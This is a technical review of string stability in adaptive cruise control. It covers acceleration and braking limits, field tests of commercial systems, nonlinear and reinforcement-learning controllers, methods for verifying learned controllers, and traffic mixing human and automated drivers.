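*Impact of Acceleration/deceleration limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the same chain of events through openpilot. When the leader pulls away, the planner's target speed jumps, but the low-level controller raises its speed setting no faster than the cap allows. When the follower matches the leader's speed, the gap is at its widest, so the planner keeps the target above the leader's speed to close it, and the setting keeps rising. The follower starts to slow only after the falling target meets the rising setting. The feedback loop adds a little more overshoot because it has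 accumulated error while the car lagged behind.

Their appendix estimates the overshoot but assumes the gap closes at the follower's full speed instead of its speed relative to the leader, so the surplus disappears far too quickly in the calculation. For a 15-metre surplus at 25 m/s and an acceleration cap of 1 m/s², their formula gives an overshoot of only about 0.6 m/s.

The pattern of the leader's speed also matters. Without caps, a string-stable linear controller damps every pattern, because any pattern is a sum of sine waves and the controller amplifies none of them. A brief peak can still be slightly higher. With caps, Zhou and colleagues found a clear overshoot when the leader changed speed once and held the new speed. When the leader soon returned to its old speed, it closed part of the surplus gap, so the follower hardly overshot at the peaks, though it still did at the end of the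 wave. A test that uses only repeated oscillations could therefore miss much of the effect.

In openpilot, the acceleration cap falls as speed rises. Zhou and colleagues describe such a cap with a straight line,

cap = 0.4 + 0.015 (40 − v)

in metres and seconds. This gives 1 m/s² at standstill and about 0.63 m/s² at 25 m/s (90 km/h). At that speed and a one-second headway, a leader that accelerates at 1.2 m/s² needs to gain only about 2.6 m/s to force an overshoot. The MPC planner uses a lower cap when there is no car ahead.

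The researchers used recordings of a Tesla Model X, a Honda Civic and a Toyota Prius to check whether commercial systems have similar limits. Each car followed a human driver who slowed down, held the lower speed for a few seconds and then accelerated back to the original speed harder than the ACC cars did. The ACC cars' highest accelerations at different speeds lay roughly on a falling line, as in openpilot, and so did their strongest decelerations. All three cars overshot the leader's speed after accelerating.

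These recordings show how hard the cars accelerated but do not prove that a programmed cap limited their acceleration. A weak response to speed differences would look similar. If K₂ were 0.3 s⁻¹, a speed difference of 3 m/s would add only 0.9 m/s² to the command. An experimenter could distinguish the two by having the leader accelerate harder, because the follower's peak acceleration would rise with a weak response but not with a cap. The overshoots do not prove there is a cap either, since a delay can cause them without one.

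### Braking caps and the risk of collision

A braking cap can cause a collision as well as an undershoot. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s when the leader brakes to a stop at 5 m/s², and the follower can brake at no more than 2.5 m/s². The follower needs at least 62.5 metres more than the leader to stop, but a one-second headway provides only 25 metres plus the standstill distance.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a milder case in which the leader braked abruptly from 25 m/s to half that speed, and the openpilot follower nearly hit it. They then changed the braking cap in a real car running openpilot and drove it towards a car standing at a red light. The openpilot car stopped by itself with the larger cap, but the driver had to take over at 10 m/s with the smaller one. They also recorded highway traffic slowing from about 55 mph (89 km/h) to a stop within ten seconds. The human driver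 braked at up to about 5 m/s², almost double the limit the researchers had seen in the ACC data.

In openpilot's linear planner, a single constant k sets how strongly the target speed responds to an error in the gap. Hard braking requires a large k, but the planner is string stable only if k is less than 2/τ. Zhou and colleagues recommend setting k at this stability limit, because in their platoon simulations it produced a shorter queue and less time in congestion than lower values. Treiber and Kesting's analysis of noise counts against that advice, because random speed variation grows as a line of cars approaches the stability limit.

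In another simulation, a platoon of ACC cars with randomly chosen settings turned one speed disturbance into several waves. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overshoots at the caps. The result depended on the order of the cars. When some of the cars were also string unstable, the caps led to unsafe gaps or crashes.

### Road tests of commercial systems

Test drivers saw signs of overshoot long before anyone studied the acceleration and braking limits. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* reports that researchers who tested three ACC cars in 2003 concluded that such cars would substantially overshoot in speed and gap when the car ahead changed speed.

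*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) uses recordings of more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 models from two makers. Each car followed a lead vehicle through four tests. In two of them, the lead vehicle's speed rose and fell in steps that lasted about a minute. In the third, it alternated between 55 mph and either 49 or 45 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In the fourth, the lead vehicle slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds at a time.

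Gunter and colleagues fitted the linear ACC rule, with a delay added, to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 fitted models were string unstable. The product K₂τ ranged from about 0.13 to 0.41, while Davis's setting requires it to be 1. Even without the delay, every model would fail the linear stability condition by a wide margin. Commercial cars can therefore amplify a gentle disturbance without reaching an acceleration or braking limit.

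The team also ran seven identical cars, at their shortest gap setting, behind a leader that braked from 50 to 44 mph. Each car slowed more than the one ahead, and the slowdown grew from 6 mph (10 km/h) for the leader to 25 mph (40 km/h) for the last car, an average increase of about 23 percent per car. The last car then fell below 25 mph, the speed at which its ACC switched off, and the driver took over. The fitted model had predicted a slowdown of only 21 mph. A braking cap could explain some of the difference, as could anything else the linear model leaves out.

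This platoon test measured how the cars responded to a slowdown, but not how well they recovered from it. The evidence about acceleration comes from the two-car tests. In those tests, Vehicle C, the only hybrid, braked very well but accelerated modestly and took a long time to close large gaps. The symmetric linear rule therefore fitted this car poorly. At the shortest gap setting, the error in its predicted gap reached 9.5 metres in the speed-dip test, the largest of any car.

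Vehicle C also seemed to perform among the best in simulation. Disturbances never grew enough to switch off the ACC in platoons of up to 15 cars, while the limit for the worst car was four. However, that ranking comes from the same symmetric model, so it is least reliable for a car whose braking and acceleration differ so much.

OpenACC, a public database from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, contains clearer evidence on acceleration. Its first version, described in *openACC* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020), covers 16 vehicles, 11 of them with commercial ACC. Two sets of tests took place on Italian motorways and a third on the AstaZero test track in Sweden.

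In one motorway run, two cars using ACC followed a human driver who accelerated from 15 to 30 m/s and then held an almost constant speed. The ACC cars' headways rose to more than three seconds during the acceleration, although the most common headways in those tests were about 0.9 and 1.3 seconds. Both cars then exceeded the leader's speed before the gaps settled.

A cap would produce this sequence. If the leader sped up by 15 m/s at just over 1.2 m/s², a follower with a 1.3-second headway and an acceleration cap of 1 m/s² would overshoot. But Makridis and colleagues also estimated response times of around two seconds for two of the ACC systems. That delay would cause an overshoot by itself because it is longer than the headway.

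The motorway tests also show that a car's typical acceleration is a poor guide to its behaviour in a disturbance. In the five-car tests, the ACC cars usually accelerated more gently than human drivers, but their acceleration and braking peaked sharply when the leader changed speed. In the first campaign, passengers felt the car approach the leader quickly and then brake uncomfortably hard, which never happened when a person drove.

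On the test track, the leader used its own ACC to slow down and speed up again, so it probably stayed within acceleration and braking limits similar to those of the cars behind it. These limits are therefore a less likely cause of the instability there. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* reports response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds from the track tests, which could explain it.

Other tests reviewed there also found string instability. Ten ACC cars tested at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary in 2021 were string unstable. Seven cars that drove nearly 500 kilometres on public roads in the Netherlands became too unstable when more than three or four of them followed one another. Longer headway settings promoted stability in the OpenACC data, but Gunter and colleagues found instability at every setting they tested.

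The type of engine may matter too. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, compared 269 cases of electric cars following on ACC with 57 cases of combustion cars, all from OpenACC. They matched cases in which the leaders had driven similarly. The electric cars had smoother speeds, shorter gaps and over 85 percent fewer critical safety events. Electric motors deliver full torque instantly from standstill, which could shorten the delay before a car speeds up. But the electric cars also ran different ACC software, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the motor.

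*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) notes that no large dataset of ACC platoons in natural traffic exists. The researchers therefore compared the 25 human drivers in Hefei with a simulated ACC platoon, using Gunter's fitted parameters. Stop-and-go waves developed in the simulated platoon but not, by their measure, in the human one. Gunter's model has no caps on acceleration or braking, so the simulation cannot show how such caps would change the result.

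### Controllers designed for limited acceleration

Some designers accept that disturbances will grow from car to car and work out how many cars can follow one another before one reaches its limit. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) does this for platoons that keep very small gaps. It defines a "desired acceleration overshoot" from the peak acceleration that each car's controller commands when the platoon sets off. If that peak were 1 m/s² for the first car and grew by 10 percent per car, the controller in the eighth car behind it would command more than 2 m/s².

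Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou (2020) changed the rule itself in *Nonlinear Adaptive Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons*, making bounded acceleration a design requirement. The linear rule doesn't meet this requirement because the acceleration it commands grows in proportion to the gap. They simulated five linear ACC cars behind a leader driving at a constant 27 m/s. Each car started at the same speed as the leader but 10 metres further back than its target distance, and some of them exceeded 30.1 m/s while catching up. In two other simulations, the leader slowed down, which led to negative speeds and a collision.

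A 2026 successor deals directly with the response to a surplus gap. Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026), in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees*, use the rule

a = (u − v)/τ + β χ(v) σ(E)

Here E is the gap error and β is a constant. The function σ levels off for large errors, so a car with a very large surplus gap does not accelerate much harder than one with a moderate surplus. The factor χ falls to zero at standstill and at the speed limit, so the gap term cannot push the car into reverse or over the limit. The speed-difference gain is 1/τ, as in Davis's result, and again the gap error of each car evolves independently of the car ahead.

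Theodosis and colleagues prove that the cars never collide, reverse or exceed the speed limit if the leader keeps to the limit and each car starts with a large enough gap. They also prove string stability without assuming small disturbances. For cars that start in equilibrium, the largest deviation from a reference speed does not grow from one car to the next. A car that starts with a gap error may still overshoot, by an amount that depends on the size of the error.

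In one of their simulations, the cars started with gaps taken from a human-driven OpenACC platoon, some more than twice the desired size. The linear rule produced very high accelerations and exceeded the speed limit of 25 m/s, while the nonlinear rule did neither. A discomfort score based on changes in acceleration was 153 with the linear rule and 18 with the nonlinear rule. When the gaps started close to their desired values, the two rules performed almost equally well.

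However, the design does not enforce a true acceleration cap, because it limits the response to the gap but not to the speed difference. With a speed limit of 20 m/s and a headway of 0.8 seconds, as in one of the simulations, the proven bound on acceleration is about 28 m/s², far beyond what an ordinary car can do. Theodosis and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are conservative, and actual accelerations would usually be much lower. But the proofs assume that the car delivers the acceleration in the formula, so they no longer apply if a separate cap reduces it. The simulations with a slower powertrain used lags of 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, much shorter than the response times measured in commercial cars.

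In *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026) include acceleration and braking limits in their proof, and these limits can differ between cars. Their earlier controller kept the gap error within a permitted band, and its command grew without bound as the error approached the edge. A car already accelerating as hard as it could would drift towards that edge. The new controller widens the band while the car is at its acceleration limit and narrows it again afterwards, which temporarily allows a larger gap than intended.

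For braking, it adds a safety distance of (v² − u²)/(2b) whenever the follower's speed v is greater than the speed u of the car ahead. Here b is the deceleration that every car in the platoon can guarantee on the steepest slope and under the worst disturbance. A car at 25 m/s behind one at 15 m/s would need an extra 40 metres if b were 5 m/s².

Trakas and colleagues prove that the cars never collide and that each follower's speed stays within a fixed offset of the range of speeds the car ahead has driven. The offset does not depend on the number of cars, but it can be large. It includes the width of the band divided by the headway, so a band 5 metres wide contributes 5 m/s at a one-second headway. The guarantee therefore allows overshoot but limits its size. In simulations with up to 100 followers, adding cars to the larger platoons hardly changed the largest deviation from the leader's speed,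 but the cars at the back responded later.

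## What training does to a controller's acceleration

Theodosis and colleagues could prove that their cruise controller was stable because they wrote its rule explicitly. A learned controller's rule comes from training, and engineers influence it only indirectly, through the controller's inputs, the commands it is permitted to give, the reward or recordings it learns from, the simulated traffic and the safety filter. Any of these can make a car slow to recover from a slowdown, even if its acceleration cap is high.

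### A wave-smoothing controller for Interstate 24

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to save fuel by smoothing stop-and-go waves on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Its network has four hidden layers of 64 units and about 13,000 adjustable parameters, while the linear ACC rule has two gains and a headway.

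The network receives the car's current speed, its speeds over the last half second, the gap and the speed of the car ahead. It also receives target speeds for the car's position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 kilometre further on. A separate speed planner calculates these targets from traffic data that are about three minutes old. In that time a wide moving jam travels 0.75 to 1 kilometre upstream, so the planner may still show slow traffic where cars have already sped up again. The controller does not depend heavily on the planner, since without it the improvement in fuel economy in the most congested test fell only from 20 to 17 percent.

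The network commands an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². During training it earned a reward at each step, which in simplified form is

reward = −0.06E − 0.02a² − 0.6L − 0.005(g/v)

Here E is the average fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 simulated human-driven cars behind it, a is the acceleration, and g/v is the time headway. L is 1 if the gap is outside the safety filter's limits, and 0 otherwise.

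This example shows how these weights affect recovery. Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s, 20 metres behind a leader that holds 20 m/s. The car accelerates steadily to 20 m/s and then holds that speed. The table adds up the acceleration and headway penalties, counted once a second for 20 seconds, and leaves out fuel.

| Acceleration | Acceleration penalty | Headway penalty | Total | Total with headway weight doubled |
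|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 1.22 |
| 1.0 m/s² | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

With the published weights, the best of the three choices is 1 m/s², well below the cap. Doubling the headway weight makes 1.5 m/s² the best. An engineer who read only the permitted range in the code would miss this difference.

The fuel term also depends on how the simulated drivers behave. Lichtlé and colleagues used the IDM with parameters that make traffic string unstable below 18 m/s, so a disturbance that the controlled car passes on grows and makes the cars behind it burn more fuel. If noise causes most waves at low speeds, as Treiber and Kesting concluded, training in string-unstable traffic may overstate the benefit of absorbing each disturbance.

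The researchers tested the controller in a simulated line of 200 cars behind a leader that followed one of six recorded speed profiles not used in training. With the controller in 4 percent of the cars, miles per gallon rose by 4 percent behind a leader in free flow and by 20 percent behind the leader with the most stop-and-go waves. When simulated drivers could change lanes, the 20 percent gain fell to 15 percent (about 13 percent less fuel), and throughput fell by 5 percent. Allowing the controlled cars larger gaps usually saved more fuel but further reduced throughput, which the reward does not include.

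### Rewards for headway, smoothness and fuel

*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026) studies how a learned controller affects road capacity. The controller's network receives the car's speed, the gap, the speed difference and a desired time headway, but no history. It commands accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². Its reward has terms for collision risk, the gap, jerk, speeding and fuel economy. The weights come from the team's earlier controller for signalized intersections.

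The gap term compares the actual gap S with the desired gap S*. With the published parameters, it simplifies to

exp(−½[ln(S/S*)]²)

A car at the desired gap earns 1 from this term, and a car at twice the desired gap still earns 0.79. If the desired gap is 30 metres, a car that follows at 60 metres loses only about a fifth of the term. A car at half the desired gap also earns 0.79, but the collision term may add a penalty.

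The jerk term is meant to make driving smoother, but its form could have the opposite effect. It is minus the fourth root of the ratio of the jerk to the largest possible jerk. Changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² in a single time step adds a penalty of about 0.64, while spreading the change over ten steps adds about 3.6 in total. The term therefore favours holding one acceleration and then changing it abruptly. A penalty on squared jerk would favour the gradual change.

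The fuel term rewards distance travelled per unit of fuel, so accelerating lowers the reward immediately. By the study's fuel formula, a two-tonne car at 72 km/h burns about seven times as much fuel per second when accelerating at 1 m/s² as at a steady speed. Recovering speed quickly might save fuel for the cars behind, but this reward counts only the controlled car's fuel use.

Kumar and colleagues trained the network on 938 recordings of one car following another, taken from 45 minutes of traffic on a California motorway in April 2005. They then simulated a chain of 100 cars behind a leader whose speed varied between 0 and 90 km/h. With a desired headway of 1.5 seconds, capacity was 1,596 cars per hour when every follower used the IDM and 1,716 when every follower used the learned controller, an increase of 7.5 percent. Capacity was only 1,632 when 75 percent of followers used the learned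 controller, so most of the gain came from switching the last 25 percent.

The headway setting affected capacity more than the type of controller did. When all the controllers were learned, capacity was 1,773 cars per hour with 60 percent of them set to a one-second headway, and 1,508 with 60 percent set to a two-second headway.

In a test on 403 other recordings, the learned controller's fuel economy was 29 percent better than the IDM's above 50 km/h and 2 percent better below it. The researchers attribute this to the IDM spending more of its time accelerating.

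Kumar and colleagues calculated flow only where the cars were moving at nearly steady speeds, so their capacity figures measure how closely cars follow one another. The figures do not measure jam outflow or the disturbance needed to trigger a breakdown, so they do not show whether the learned cars recover well from a slowdown. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one simulated leader trajectory.

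### Training traffic with few recoveries

A reward influences behaviour only in situations that occur during training. Lichtlé and colleagues chose four recorded trajectories with repeated changes between low and high speeds, because long stretches of free flow would have diluted the training. Each run replayed 50 seconds of a trajectory. A car accelerating at 0.5 m/s² takes 60 seconds to reach 30 m/s from standstill, so no run could include all of such a gentle recovery or its later effects.

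Imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded driving, is even more prone to this problem. Suppose that recoveries from low speed make up 1 percent of the recordings, and that the network's acceleration is typically wrong by 0.5 m/s² in recoveries and 0.1 m/s² elsewhere. Its overall root-mean-square error is then 0.11 m/s², and making the recoveries as accurate as the rest would reduce this only to 0.10 m/s². If the recorded drivers are slow to start, even a network that copies them perfectly will be slow too.

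*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) warns of a related danger in steering, where a network that appears to imitate its expert accurately can still destabilize the car in situations the expert's data doesn't cover.

The acceleration a controller produces also depends on the vehicle. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), a learned controller damps traffic oscillations by commanding a percentage of full throttle or full braking. The simulated vehicles can differ in mass, drag, engine response and tyre grip. With the same driving force and no resistance, a car 20 percent heavier accelerates about 17 percent less, a difference that would not show up in a test of the network alone.

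### Filters that brake and filters that accelerate

Most safety filters exist to prevent collisions, so they override the network by braking. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a small network that chooses between braking, idling and accelerating, and takes the slowest option if its outputs tie. The paper uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software and physical motion, to derive a check on the network's choices. This check can show that the car stays safe behind another vehicle, but not that it will leave a jam promptly, because a car that never accelerated would also be safe.

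The Interstate 24 controller has a filter that can both brake and accelerate the car. It brakes at 3 m/s² when a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the time to collision falls to six seconds. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a 40-metre gap, the filter brakes once the car ahead slows to 17 m/s, even though the gap would take about 13 seconds to close at that speed difference. The filter accelerates the car at 1.5 m/s² when the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer.

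Between these limits, the network alone sets the car's acceleration. When both cars travel at 20 m/s, the limits are gaps of 22 and 120 metres. At 5 m/s they are 10 and 120 metres, and a 120-metre gap is a headway of 24 seconds. The rule that makes a car catch up is therefore weakest at the low speeds at which cars leave jams.

Filters also affect what the network learns. The penalty of 0.6 for a gap outside the limits is more than three times the largest acceleration penalty (0.18, for full braking), so training strongly discourages gaps near either limit. If a filter could only brake, and the reward penalized only its interventions, the network would have a reason to keep larger gaps but no matching reason to shorten them.

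### The 100-vehicle experiment near Nashville

In the week of 14 November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium sent 100 specially equipped cars into morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team drove on five days and tested both model-based and AI controllers. The project's final report, *CIRCLES*, estimates that the controlled cars made up a little over 2 percent of the traffic around them, about half the lowest share Lichtlé and colleagues simulated.

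*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, in which a central speed planner sent target speeds over the mobile network and a controller in each car combined them with local measurements. The Toyota RAV4s accepted acceleration commands, but in the Nissan Rogues and Cadillac XT5s the software could change only the speed and gap settings of the manufacturer's ACC. A learned controller could limit these cars' speed with a low speed setting, but the factory ACC determined how hard they accelerated after a slowdown.

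*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team took its learned controllers from simulation to the road. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's account, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) makes a broader claim of lower energy consumption for all drivers. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because savings close to a controlled car do not show what happened to traffic further away.

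The experiment showed that researchers could run such controllers in different makes of car in live traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that, in the same experiment, a single RAV4 locally dissipated a stop-and-go wave in heavy traffic, as shown by trajectories recovered from roadside video. That car used a hand-designed controller, so the result does not establish what a learned one can do.

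Several features of the experiment make it hard to attribute any benefit to a particular controller. The team could choose the next test's controller using data less than 24 hours old, so the five days were not five repetitions of the same trial. The team could not observe the same traffic without the controlled cars, and demand varies from day to day. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes an agent-based simulation used to evaluate traffic, but a simulated comparison depends on how well the model represents human drivers. The roadside cameras recorded movement but not fuel use, so fuel savings in other people's cars have to be estimated with a model.

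The evidence is also weakest at low speeds. In the single-car test, some events could disengage the controller. If this happened when the researchers expected traffic to stay below 20 mph (32 km/h) for some time, they asked the driver to follow the controller's commands by hand. Manual driving can show whether the commands are useful, but not how promptly an automated car would carry them out as it leaves a jam.

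A future experiment could measure the effect of learned acceleration by switching randomly between two controllers that differ only in how they speed up, and comparing jam outflow as well as fuel use.

### Why a network has no fixed gains

A network has no constants like K₁ and K₂. An engineer can calculate, for example, how strongly its acceleration responds to a small change in the gap, but this response usually varies with the situation.

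Let f_g, f_u and f_v be the slopes of the commanded acceleration with respect to the gap, the speed of the car ahead and the car's own speed. Repeating the earlier derivation with these slopes gives the condition for small disturbances not to grow:

f_v² − f_u² ≥ 2f_g

For the linear rule, this is the same as the condition on K₁, K₂ and τ. Suppose a network has slopes f_g = 0.1, f_u = 0.6 and f_v = −0.8 at 30 m/s. The left side is 0.28 and the right side is 0.20, so the network passes. If f_u is 0.5 and f_v is −0.6 at 8 m/s, the left side is only 0.11 and the network fails, which a high-speed motorway test would not reveal.

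The simple condition does not apply to a network that uses past speeds, because such a network has additional slopes. The calculation also fails at a cap, where all the slopes are zero, and at the point where a filter takes over, because the acceleration can jump there.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* that a test with small disturbances can be misleading. They simulated a line of human-driven cars and cars driven by a reinforcement-learning controller, and applied a speed disturbance with a 15-second period. At an amplitude of 4 m/s, the largest ratio of one car's speed variation to that of the car ahead was 1.0011, almost exactly at the stability limit of 1. At an amplitude of 7 m/s, the largest ratio was 4.6.

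The larger wave requires peak accelerations of about 2.9 m/s², compared with 1.7 m/s² for the smaller one, so limits on acceleration may have contributed. The study does not separate the causes. A linear analysis would have predicted the same ratio at both amplitudes.

### Four ways to analyse a learned controller

Linearizing at many operating points takes the least work. The engineer finds combinations of speed and gap at which the network holds a steady speed, calculates the slopes there and applies the stability condition. Passing means that sufficiently small disturbances do not grow at those points, but the test does not establish how small they must be. It also guarantees nothing between the points unless the engineer can bound how quickly the slopes change. Zhou, Wu and colleagues criticize an earlier framework that approximates learned controllers by linear models because they consider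 its errors too large for rigorous verification.

A tester can measure the frequency response, the ratio G of the follower's speed variation to the leader's, without access to the network. In a real car, the measurement includes the effects of delays, filters and caps. G can depend on the amplitude of the leader's speed variation, so the tester has to vary amplitude as well as period. Five speeds, six periods, four amplitudes and three gap settings make 360 runs, or 30 hours at five minutes each. The result holds only for the tested waves, because a nonlinear car's response to a mixture of waves is not the sum of its responses to each one.

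A third method is to search for the worst-case leader. An optimization program repeatedly alters a simulated leader's speed, within realistic limits, to find the pattern that causes the most trouble. One bad pattern proves that the simulated controller can fail, but an unsuccessful search doesn't rule out failure. Searching for the lowest speed among the followers will find over-deceleration but may miss a car that recovers too slowly. To find that fault, the program could search for the largest surplus gap 30 seconds after the leader has regained its speed.

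Formal verification can cover every state within a chosen range. Zhou, Wu and colleagues train a second network to assign each car a number V that is zero in steady traffic and grows as the car's speed and gap depart from it. At each time step, V must satisfy

next Vᵢ ≤ Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|

The sum covers the car and the vehicles that directly affect it, and dᵢ is an outside disturbance. Each car's weights γᵢⱼ must add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, for example, the largest V in the platoon at least halves within seven steps once the disturbances stop.

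A verification program searches for a state that violates the inequality. If it finds one, the researchers add that state and similar ones to the training data and retrain the controller and the certificate together. The retrained controller kept the measured ratio at about 0.993 at both amplitudes. Full retraining and verification for a 50-car platoon did not finish within four hours, but treating equivalent cars as one case reduced the time for verification alone to about 47 seconds.

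The formal guarantee bounds disturbances regardless of how many cars are in the platoon, but does not require each car's speed variation to be smaller than that of the car ahead. The proof covers a limited range of states around one steady condition. It allows for errors in the learned model of the vehicles, but assumes that the researchers know how sharply the real vehicles' behaviour can change. The simulated automated cars carried out acceleration commands without a powertrain delay.

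Other work builds the guarantee into the controller's design. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a reinforcement-learning controller by Liu and colleagues (2026) whose string stability is guaranteed. The controller is designed for a prescribed order of vehicles, with human drivers between connected automated cars, and a single lane change on an open road can break that order.

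## Where human drivers and automated cars share the road

Stability results for a line of identical cars assume that no car joins or leaves the line, which isn't true on a two-lane road, where cars change lanes. In Kerner's simulation of such a road, six extra cars from a ramp were enough to start a lasting queue, even though every car followed the same string-stable ACC rule.

### Lane changes between identical automated cars

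Near the ramp, cars in the right lane slow down behind merging cars. When a slowed car moves to the left lane, it can speed up, and so can the car that was behind it. Kerner counts each such move as over-acceleration. The simulated cars made about 6.1 of these moves per minute in free flow but about 2.8 after the queue had formed, which according to Kerner is too few to dissolve it.

Cars changed lanes less often because they had less room. A car changed lanes only if it would be at least 0.2 seconds behind the new car ahead and at least 0.6 seconds in front of the new car behind. The car takes up 7.5 metres, or 0.225 seconds of travel at 120 km/h, so it needed a headway of about 1.03 seconds in the left lane. The average headway was 1.175 seconds in free flow and close to one second in the queue.

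The fall in lane changing therefore depends on how these safety margins compare with the desired headway of one second. If cars accepted 0.4 seconds to the car behind instead of 0.6, an average gap in the queue would be long enough for a lane change at any speed above about 68 km/h. However, Kerner reports that breakdown still needs a disturbance above a critical size when the cars are string unstable or follow a different ACC model, so this result does not depend on a single car-following rule.

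Lane changes can also trigger a breakdown, because each one puts a slow car in front of faster traffic. In a run with 740 cars per hour from the ramp, free flow lasted about 20 minutes, until two slow cars moved to the left lane one after the other and the cars behind them braked hard. The rate of lane changing dropped only after that. In another run, free flow broke down when a single car with a top speed of 110 km/h, 10 km/h below the others, passed the ramp.

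Kerner's *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* describes a comparable single-lane case in which string-stable ACC cars kept traffic flowing freely past a ramp. That road carried 2,320 cars per hour, about 87 percent of its maximum, while the two-lane road carried more than 99 percent of its maximum. The two results do not conflict, but they do not show whether the second lane or the higher flow caused the different outcomes.

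### A stability criterion for mixed lines of cars

In a mixed line, each follower has its own ratio G of its speed variation to that of the car ahead. The last car's variation is the leader's variation multiplied by every follower's G. A wave is smaller at the back of the line than at the front if the product of the G values is below 1 at the wave's frequency. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) applies this criterion to lines of 100 vehicles and classifies a line as unstable if the product exceeds 1.001 at any frequency.

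For slow waves, the product reduces to a sum. A car with the linear ACC rule multiplies a wave of low angular frequency ω by about 1 − Mω²/2, where

M = (2K₂τ + K₁τ² − 2)/K₁

M is positive for a string-stable car and negative for an unstable one. Slow waves shrink along the line if the sum of all the followers' M values is positive.

Two settings from Kerner's single-lane study, both with a headway of 1.1 seconds, show why averaging the constants of different cars can mislead. A car with K₁ = 0.14 and K₂ = 0.9 is stable, with an M of about 1.07, while one with K₁ = 0.5 and K₂ = 0.2 is unstable, with an M of about −1.91. The M values of two stable cars and one unstable car add up to 0.23, so a line made of such groups damps slow waves. However, a car with the mean constants of the three, K₁ = 0.26 and K₂ = 0.67, has an M of about −0.84, which wrongly implies that the waves grow. Lyu and colleagues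 cite earlier work that also found that treating mixed traffic as uniform overestimated its instability.

The share of string-stable cars is not enough information either. Kerner also used K₁ = 0.7 and K₂ = 0.55, which satisfy the stability condition but give an M of only 0.08, so it would take 24 of these cars to offset one of the unstable cars.

The order of the cars does not change the product of their G values, but it does change how much speeds vary within the line. Suppose that five cars have a G of 1.3, five have a G of 0.75, and the leader's speed varies by 2 m/s either way. The last car's speed varies by about 1.8 m/s in any order. If the five amplifying cars come first, the variation reaches 7.4 m/s in the middle of the line, but if the two types alternate, it never exceeds 2.6 m/s.

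This difference matters when the cars' acceleration is capped. For a wave with a period of 40 seconds, a speed variation of 7.4 m/s requires a peak acceleration of about 1.2 m/s², while 2.6 m/s requires only 0.4 m/s². With a cap of 1 m/s², some cars in the first line would reach the cap, but none in the second would. A car at its cap no longer has a fixed G, so the product is not a valid test for the first line.

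The order of cars also matters if drivers respond differently to human-driven and automated cars ahead of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat a human behind an automated car, an automated car behind a human, and the two pairs of the same type as separate cases. They also vary how strongly cars of one type cluster. If 20 percent of cars are automated and the order is random, the car behind an automated car is also automated 20 percent of the time. At a clustering intensity of 0.5, on a scale where 1 is complete clustering, this rises to 60 percent.

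### Human leaders and cut-ins

In a line of ACC cars like Davis's, only the first follower is exposed to a leader that accelerates harder than the cap allows, but in mixed traffic every ACC car directly behind a human driver is. If the cars are in random order, these ACC cars make up 16 percent of all traffic when the ACC share is 20 or 80 percent, and 25 percent when it is 50 percent.

A test in which one cruise-controlled car leads another can fail to reveal this problem. Zhou and colleagues note that all the disturbances in their earlier study came from cruise controllers, whereas the overshoots in their later recordings appeared behind a human driver.

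The surplus gap that opens behind a fast-accelerating leader gives other drivers room to cut in. With the safety margins in Kerner's two-lane simulation, a car changing lanes at 25 m/s needs a gap of 27.5 metres. A one-second gap at that speed is only 25 metres, but a surplus of three metres makes the lane change possible.

Suppose the surplus is 18 metres, so the gap is 43 metres, and a car 7.5 metres long moves into the middle of it. The ACC car is now about 18 metres behind the new car, but its target gap is 25 metres. With K₁ = 0.3 and K₂ = 0.9, it brakes at about 2.2 m/s² if the new car is travelling at the same speed, and at about 4 m/s² if the new car is 2 m/s slower. The cars behind then slow down too, because the ACC car was slow to accelerate and left room for the new car.

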